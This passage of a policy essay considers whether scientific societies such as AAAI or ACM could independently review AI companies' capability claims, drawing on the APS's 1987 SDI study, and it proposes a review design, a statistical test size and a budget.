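ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. The APS study took 21 months, by its chairman's count. A study of that length that started at ARC-AGI-3's launch would come out in December 2027, and its central finding would have been wrong for more than a year.

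The two November scores also show why a requirement has to specify the setup. The standard score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. When assessing danger, what usually matters is how much a determined user could achieve, and the adapted score is a better measure of that.

SDIO complained in 1987 that the APS report was a snapshot, but the performance gaps it identified were so large, and the hardware improved so slowly, that most of the gaps lasted for years. Reviewers of AI have much less time before their findings go out of date. If a capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows a hundredfold in 31 months. At that rate, even the 10,000-fold gap that the APS panel found for excimer lasers would close in a little over five years.

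A slow review could still produce findings that last. Better models won't invalidate a proved theorem or change the fact that a model captured AISI's network in April. They also won't remove a mismatch between a formal theorem and the announcement, although the company may correct it. Epoch's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws will also be useful for judging later models. Scores, rankings, prices and the sizes of gaps go out of date much faster, and so does any finding that models cannot do something.

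Epoch published its review about nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced and two days after Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5. The review's conclusions still held because Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking. If the improvement had been larger, Epoch would have needed new data for its analysis of exploitation, but its doubts about the discovery figures would still have been sound.

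Reviewers can also use AI to work faster. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents an AI proof-checking system that found nontrivial mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems. Human experts might have needed a lot of work to find these mistakes. A panel using such a system would still have to confirm the mistakes, but that is usually quicker than searching for them.

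### Testing without a theory

The strongest reason to doubt that the 1987 method carries over to frontier AI is that physicists had a theory of light, which let Carter calculate the greatest possible brightness of a laser with a 10-metre mirror before anyone had built the mirror. No equation predicts from a model's size and training how many steps of an attack it will complete. Researchers have trends, but those summarise what past models did, and AISI's estimate of one trend fell by about 40% in three months.

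Many claims about AI are empirical, so a panel can check them with a good test rather than derive the answer. Physicists have recently found that such tests are hard to write. A group at Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers from AI models that had been marked wrong on six physics tests, and only 12 contained physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The rest came from problems such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers. Scores for leading models had been as low as 30%, and after corrections they rose to as much as 94%. In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), Sous, a member of the group, notes that the original scores had made physics look like one of the last subjects to resist AI.

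Another group of physicists wrote 50 problems from their own unpublished research, so that no model could have seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the physicists showed it their solutions to the rest, it pointed out subtle errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50, as Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Only experts in the field could confirm those errors, and a scientific society's members could do this kind of checking well without any theory of how the models think.

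A good test also needs a fair sample. A company that announces its model's best proofs shows what the model can sometimes do, but not how often it succeeds. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures instead. Its graders may call a proof inconclusive if they can neither confirm it nor find a decisive defect, but not merely because the proof is difficult.

So the reply is largely right about results and measured skills, but much weaker when a claim goes beyond the conditions of the test. The APS panel could use the physics of light to extend a laboratory measurement to a target 2,000 km away. AISI has no comparable way to extend its results from an undefended network to a defended one, so it has to build the defended network and let the model attack it.

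## Could computing and AI societies carry out such reviews?

Physicists could repair faulty AI tests in their own field with only expertise and time. A society would also need a company's cooperation to check the company's claims about a model it keeps mostly private. The obvious candidate for such a review is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers. The other two candidates are ACM and the IEEE, the computing societies that took no side on SDI's software.

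### Who could start one

AAAI could begin quickly because its bylaws let the president appoint a committee to study an issue with the consent of a four-person executive committee, which includes the president. The bylaws also forbid AAAI to spend a substantial part of its effort on influencing legislation, which suits a technical review. The membership rule might be an obstacle, because committee members must belong to AAAI unless the full council resolves otherwise, and a review of hacking claims would need computer-security specialists who may not belong.

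AI developers contribute little of AAAI's income. ProPublica's *Association For The Advancement Of Artificial Intelligence* puts its 2024 revenue at $5.1 million, about 90% of it from "program services", which would normally include conference fees and sponsorship. AAAI (2025) lists six developers of large models among the sponsors of its January 2026 conference: Alibaba, Amazon, Xiaomi, Huawei, Baidu and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At the list prices in the sponsor programme, also from AAAI (2025), the six would have paid about $130,000 in total, less than 3% of a year's revenue. AAAI (2024) shows that only Baidu, of the six, had sponsored the previous conference.

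Personal ties are more of a worry. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon sat on AAAI's council in 2024, the year he joined OpenAI's board of directors. AAAI's bylaws limit how many councillors can be "interested persons", but the term covers only people AAAI pays and their relatives, so a seat on an AI company's board doesn't count.

ACM is far richer, with revenue of $88.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Association For Computing Machinery Inc*. ACM's *Sponsorship Levels* lists $25,000 or more for the top sponsors of its 2026 AI summit, so a sponsor paying that amount adds little to its budget. Its Technology Policy Council publishes reports on new technology, including one in 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes four gaps the council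 found in accountability for agents' actions. Identifying these gaps is useful to lawmakers, but it is different from testing what one company's agent can do.

IEEE-USA, the IEEE's American arm, has an AI committee that drafts policy statements. Other officers review each statement, and the board must approve it. They decide whether the organisation wants to take a position, which is different from checking a calculation. The statements also guide lobbying. *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for instance, recommends how governments should regulate AI.

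IEEE-USA is also unclear about whose views its positions represent. According to IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees*, they reflect "a consensus viewpoint" of its American members. But in a statement on internet platforms that it supplied to Maryland's legislature, IEEE-USA presents its position as the judgement of "a group of U.S. IEEE members with expertise". The APS Council had the same problem in 1987. An organisation that lobbies on AI could still lend experts to a review, but it would be a poor choice to run one.

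### What AAAI did in 2025

AAAI has already organised a large study. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then its president, chose 24 researchers to assess the state of the field. According to AAAI (2025), they worked from the summer of 2024 to the following spring, mostly in monthly online calls, and met in person for one full day. Their report has 17 chapters, on subjects from reasoning to geopolitics. The study had a precedent in the panel on long-term AI futures that an earlier AAAI president commissioned in 2008.

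Four of the 25 people on the panel, counting Rossi, were affiliated with companies. One was at IBM, one at Microsoft and two at Sony, one of whom was also a professor. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write individual chapters. Nobody listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

AAAI also surveyed its community and got 475 replies, about a fifth of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. These are the best figures available on how AAAI's community divides between universities and companies, although the respondents may not be typical members. It is unclear how many ACM and IEEE members work for AI companies.

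The study took less than half as long as the APS's, but it was much easier because the panel summarised a field and reported opinions. It didn't test any company's claim, and the report mentions neither confidential information nor a separate review committee. A committee might have caught a small mistake in the chapter on factual accuracy, which credits Google with SimpleQA, a test OpenAI created. The panel presented its findings as its members' own opinions. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a parallel study for the Computing Research Association, relied on roundtable discussions and carried a similar disclaimer.

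The survey does show some demand for reviews. Three-quarters of those who answered the evaluation questions agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was holding back research. In AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, 78% of those who answered favoured a community effort to fact-check claims about AI, and 61% wanted an annual rating of how mature the technology was for various tasks. But only 36% of the survey's respondents answered that part, so the 78% amounts to about 130 people, who had chosen the topic because it interested them.

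Another 74% wanted recorded public debates, which AAAI has partly provided. AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) describes video discussions of the report's chapters that AAAI was releasing by January 2026. Fact-checking is harder because the checkers need a more reliable basis for their judgments than their own opinions.

Those opinions could also make companies wary. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with two forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that systems pointing towards human-level general AI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that they could arrive as early as 2026. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82% wanted public control of such a system if a private company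 built it.

A company could reasonably suspect that a panel drawn from this community would start out doubting the company. The survey also predates most of the results in mathematics and hacking that a panel would now judge, so some of the doubters have probably changed their minds. In any case, the survey is as poor a guide to a model's abilities as the polls of physicists were to a laser's power.

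### Contracts instead of clearances

The Pentagon encouraged the APS study, and SDIO, which had to defend its budget every year, wanted scientists' support. No AI company needs a society's approval in the same way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes more openness about AI research inside companies, mostly about information that no law requires them to disclose.

A company might still agree, because outsiders often disbelieve what it says about its own models. The physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof wanted a professional society to host a discussion of publication delays. This shows that experts who have worked on a company's terms can see a use for a society, though these physicists weren't inviting one to review a model.

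Company secrets are easier to negotiate over than military ones. A company owns most of its secrets and can decide within a day to let a panel publish one. It can also agree to the rules for deletions before the panel starts work, whereas SDIO's requirements changed during the review. A reviewer who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit rather than the prison term a physicist risked by leaking classified information in 1987, although deliberately stealing trade secrets is also a crime.

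However, a company can end the arrangement whenever the contract allows, without having to answer to Congress. Its lawyers will also want strict confidentiality terms, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The biggest practical difference is who can sit on the panel. In 1987, specialists from the weapons laboratories could see SDIO's results because they all worked, directly or indirectly, for the same government. Many of the people with comparable knowledge of a company's models work for its competitors, and no company will show them its methods. A panel would have to rely on academics and on former employees, some of whom still own shares or have old confidentiality agreements.

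Some of the secrets would belong to other people. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the model's developer can't give permission to publish the flaw before the bank has fixed it. A panel member who knows an unpublished result about a publicly traded company may also have to avoid trading its shares. And AAAI's bylaws let any member inspect the association's "books and records" for a proper purpose. That rule is probably meant for accounts and minutes, but a panel would be wise to leave confidential files on the developer's computers.

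The APS's experience with deletions has a recent parallel. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, which wasn't true of its other reports. Approval by a communications department is worse than a security review because that department's job is to protect the company's reputation, though METR at least told its readers about the requirement.

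A society can meet the remaining conditions without a company's permission. AAAI's council can accept gifts for a special purpose, so a foundation could pay for a review, as two foundations did for the APS's 1987 study. A society can ask panel members to declare their consulting work and shares as well as their employers. Neither the APS nor AAAI's 2025 panel published such declarations. A society can also appoint a separate review committee.

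### Who already looks inside

Other organisations already do parts of the job. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments began after a 2023 summit, brings together more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second full edition came out in February 2026. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise existing research each year.

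| Reviewer | What it can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Restricted models, by testing them directly | A government body |
| US government, under the June 2026 order | New models, up to 30 days before release | The administration |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Its chair and writers |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | Its members |
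| National Academies | Classified material when a sponsor arranges access | The Academies, after their own review |
| METR and similar organisations | Unreleased models, on terms the company accepts | The organisation, sometimes with the company's approval |
| Epoch AI | Public evidence | Epoch AI |

The bodies that are freest to publish mostly have the least access to the models. A panel that summarises published research can comment freely on a company's claim, but it can't rerun the model on a harder test. AISI comes closest to having both freedom and access, since it tested Claude Mythos Preview itself and published the failures as well as the successes. But it still depends on companies' cooperation and belongs to a government with its own plans for AI.

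Governments' priorities may also differ from those of other groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations before an international session in 2026 that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference could affect what a government institute measures, even if its measurements are accurate.

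Companies also have a say in how outsiders assess them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025.

### What can outsiders learn from the American arrangement?

The closest thing in the United States to SDIO's classified briefings is a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. A June 2026 executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, set out the framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the day after the order.

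The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

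Outside scientists can read the order and observe that a model disappeared and returned, but they can't see which tests the government ran, what score would have been acceptable or why officials changed their minds. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full list of hacking tests would help attackers and companies that wanted to train for the tests. It's harder to see why the general method or the number of models tested would need to be secret.

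A society couldn't complete a review in the 30 days before a release, but it could examine the government's tests afterwards. Officials would have to share the tests with a few cleared reviewers and let them publish a judgement of the method, and nothing made public so far provides for this. Such a review would resemble the 1987 study more closely than a review of a company would, because the information would again belong to the government.

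### The case for, and the case against

The main attraction of a society is that it could get closer to a model than Epoch AI can and would have no product to sell or licence to grant. Its rivals have these qualities only separately. Its members work in universities and companies and disagree about how far existing methods will go. If a panel that included a known sceptic and a known enthusiast agreed on a result, both camps would find it harder to dismiss. This worked reasonably well for the APS, whose critics attacked the panel's arithmetic far more effectively than they attacked its membership.

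Companies should also be more willing to talk to a society because it has no regulatory role. This advantage is smaller than it was before June, because a company now has to consider that the government might read the society's report and act on it. Companies also have good reason to refuse a review if they expect a bad result and to accept if they expect a good one, so the reviews that take place would tend to be favorable. A society could reduce this bias by inviting several companies to take the same test and naming those that declined.

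The case against starts with the field's dependence on AI companies, of which sponsorship is the smallest part. AAAI's panel observed that more and more researchers work for companies because companies have the hardware. Professors need computing time, and their students need jobs. The panel's chapter on ethics and safety raises but doesn't answer the question of whether partnerships between universities and industry would create "too large a conflict of interest". Physicists in 1987 also depended on military money, but they could do most of their calculations with pencil and paper, while an AI panel can't do its main work without the company's model.

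Speed is a bigger problem. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) counts about eighteen frontier models from leading laboratories in eight months. At that rate, about 47 new models would be released during a study as long as the APS's, which took 21 months. Volunteers with other jobs who meet once a month can't keep up, and AISI already has full-time staff and working tests.

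Division among the members matters less. It can make it hard for a society to adopt a policy, but a panel that limits itself to a measurement doesn't need the members to agree on anything else.

These objections are close to decisive against a society that tried to test every new model. AISI would do that sooner and probably better. The objections are much weaker against an occasional review of one important claim that existing bodies have left unsettled, particularly if the society hires people to run the tests and lets its eminent members design and judge them.

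### A review that could work

A good first subject would be how many more serious, confirmed flaws a new model finds than its predecessor when both are tested on the same programs with the same budget. Epoch AI could not make this comparison from public evidence.

The company should have to say in advance how large an improvement it claims, because this determines the size of the test. Suppose the new model really finds *r* times as many flaws as the old one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the old model needs to find roughly

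number of flaws ≈ 7.84 × (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* − 1)²

If the new model is twice as good, the panel needs about 24 flaws. If it is 50% better, the panel needs about 78, and if it is 20% better, about 430. The formula treats each discovery as independent, but flaws tend to cluster in badly written programs, so the panel should plan for more. A claimed "leap" can therefore be tested with fairly few flaws, while testing a modest improvement might not be worth the effort.

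AAAI could appoint a panel of ten, with security specialists from outside its membership, and ACM could appoint the review committee. The two societies aren't fully independent, since ACM helped to sponsor AAAI's 2026 conference, but this arrangement is better than having one society check its own work. Nobody on the panel should work for the company or a competitor. Members would publish their employers, consulting, grants and relevant shareholdings for the previous three years. Company engineers could answer questions but would not vote.

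The access agreement should be in place before there is a claim to dispute, because lawyers could easily spend longer negotiating it than the panel spends on the tests. It would guarantee that the panel could use both models throughout the review, in the exact versions the company's claim describes, and see complete records of every attempt. It would also let the panel choose the programs without telling the company. If the company withdrew early, the panel could say so and publish what it had found.

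The company could ask for deletions on only four grounds: an unfixed flaw, practical help for attackers, personal data, or a specific trade secret listed in the agreement. It could not ask for a deletion because a passage was embarrassing. The company would have 14 days to identify each passage and give its reason, and silence would count as consent. An arbiter both sides had chosen beforehand would settle disputes within a week.

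The published report would show where each deletion was made and why, and the panel would state whether any deletion affected its conclusions. The panel could also publish a digital fingerprint of each missing passage, a short code computed from the text that can't be used to recover it. When the flaw is fixed and the passage is published, readers can compute the code again and confirm that nobody has altered the wording.

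| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Fix the question and the test plan, and publish everything except the names of the programs |
| 4–12 | Run both models and confirm the flaws |
| 13–15 | Write the draft |
| 16–17 | The company, the review committee and invited critics all read it |
| 18–19 | Settle disputed deletions and correct mistakes |
| 20 | Publish, with the company's reply |

At the rate the Atlantic Council found, the leading laboratories would release about ten more models in those 20 weeks. The comparison would still be valid for the two models tested, and once the flaws were fixed, the panel could publish its test programs so that others could test later models. If the schedule slips, the panel should keep the weeks for outside reading, because critics found the APS's errors of 1987 and 2022 only after publication.

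The society would name a corrections editor who had not served on the panel. The editor would acknowledge a complaint within a week and normally rule within 30 days. On the day an error was confirmed, a notice at the top of the report would show the old wording beside the new. The society would also write to everyone it had briefed. The APS took almost four months to admit its 2022 errors publicly, about as long as this whole review would last.

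The cost depends mainly on people's time. The budget below assumes that an expert's work costs $5,000 a week, and its other figures are rough allowances.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten panel members, half time for 20 weeks | $500,000 |
| Three engineers, full time for 20 weeks | $300,000 |
| Five reviewers, two weeks each | $50,000 |
| Computing, with the models at normal prices | $200,000 |
| Independent confirmation of flaws | $100,000 |
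| Lawyers, arbiter, travel and publication | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$1.3 million** |

The two foundation grants for the 1987 study came to $400,000, or about $1.2 million in today's money, since consumer prices have roughly tripled. Counting the APS's own funds and the time its members mostly gave for free, that study was more expensive than the new one would be. AAAI's 2024 surplus of $689,000 would cover about half of the new budget, which is about 1.5% of ACM's yearly revenue. Foundations could pay the rest, provided their own wealth isn't largely in AI company shares.
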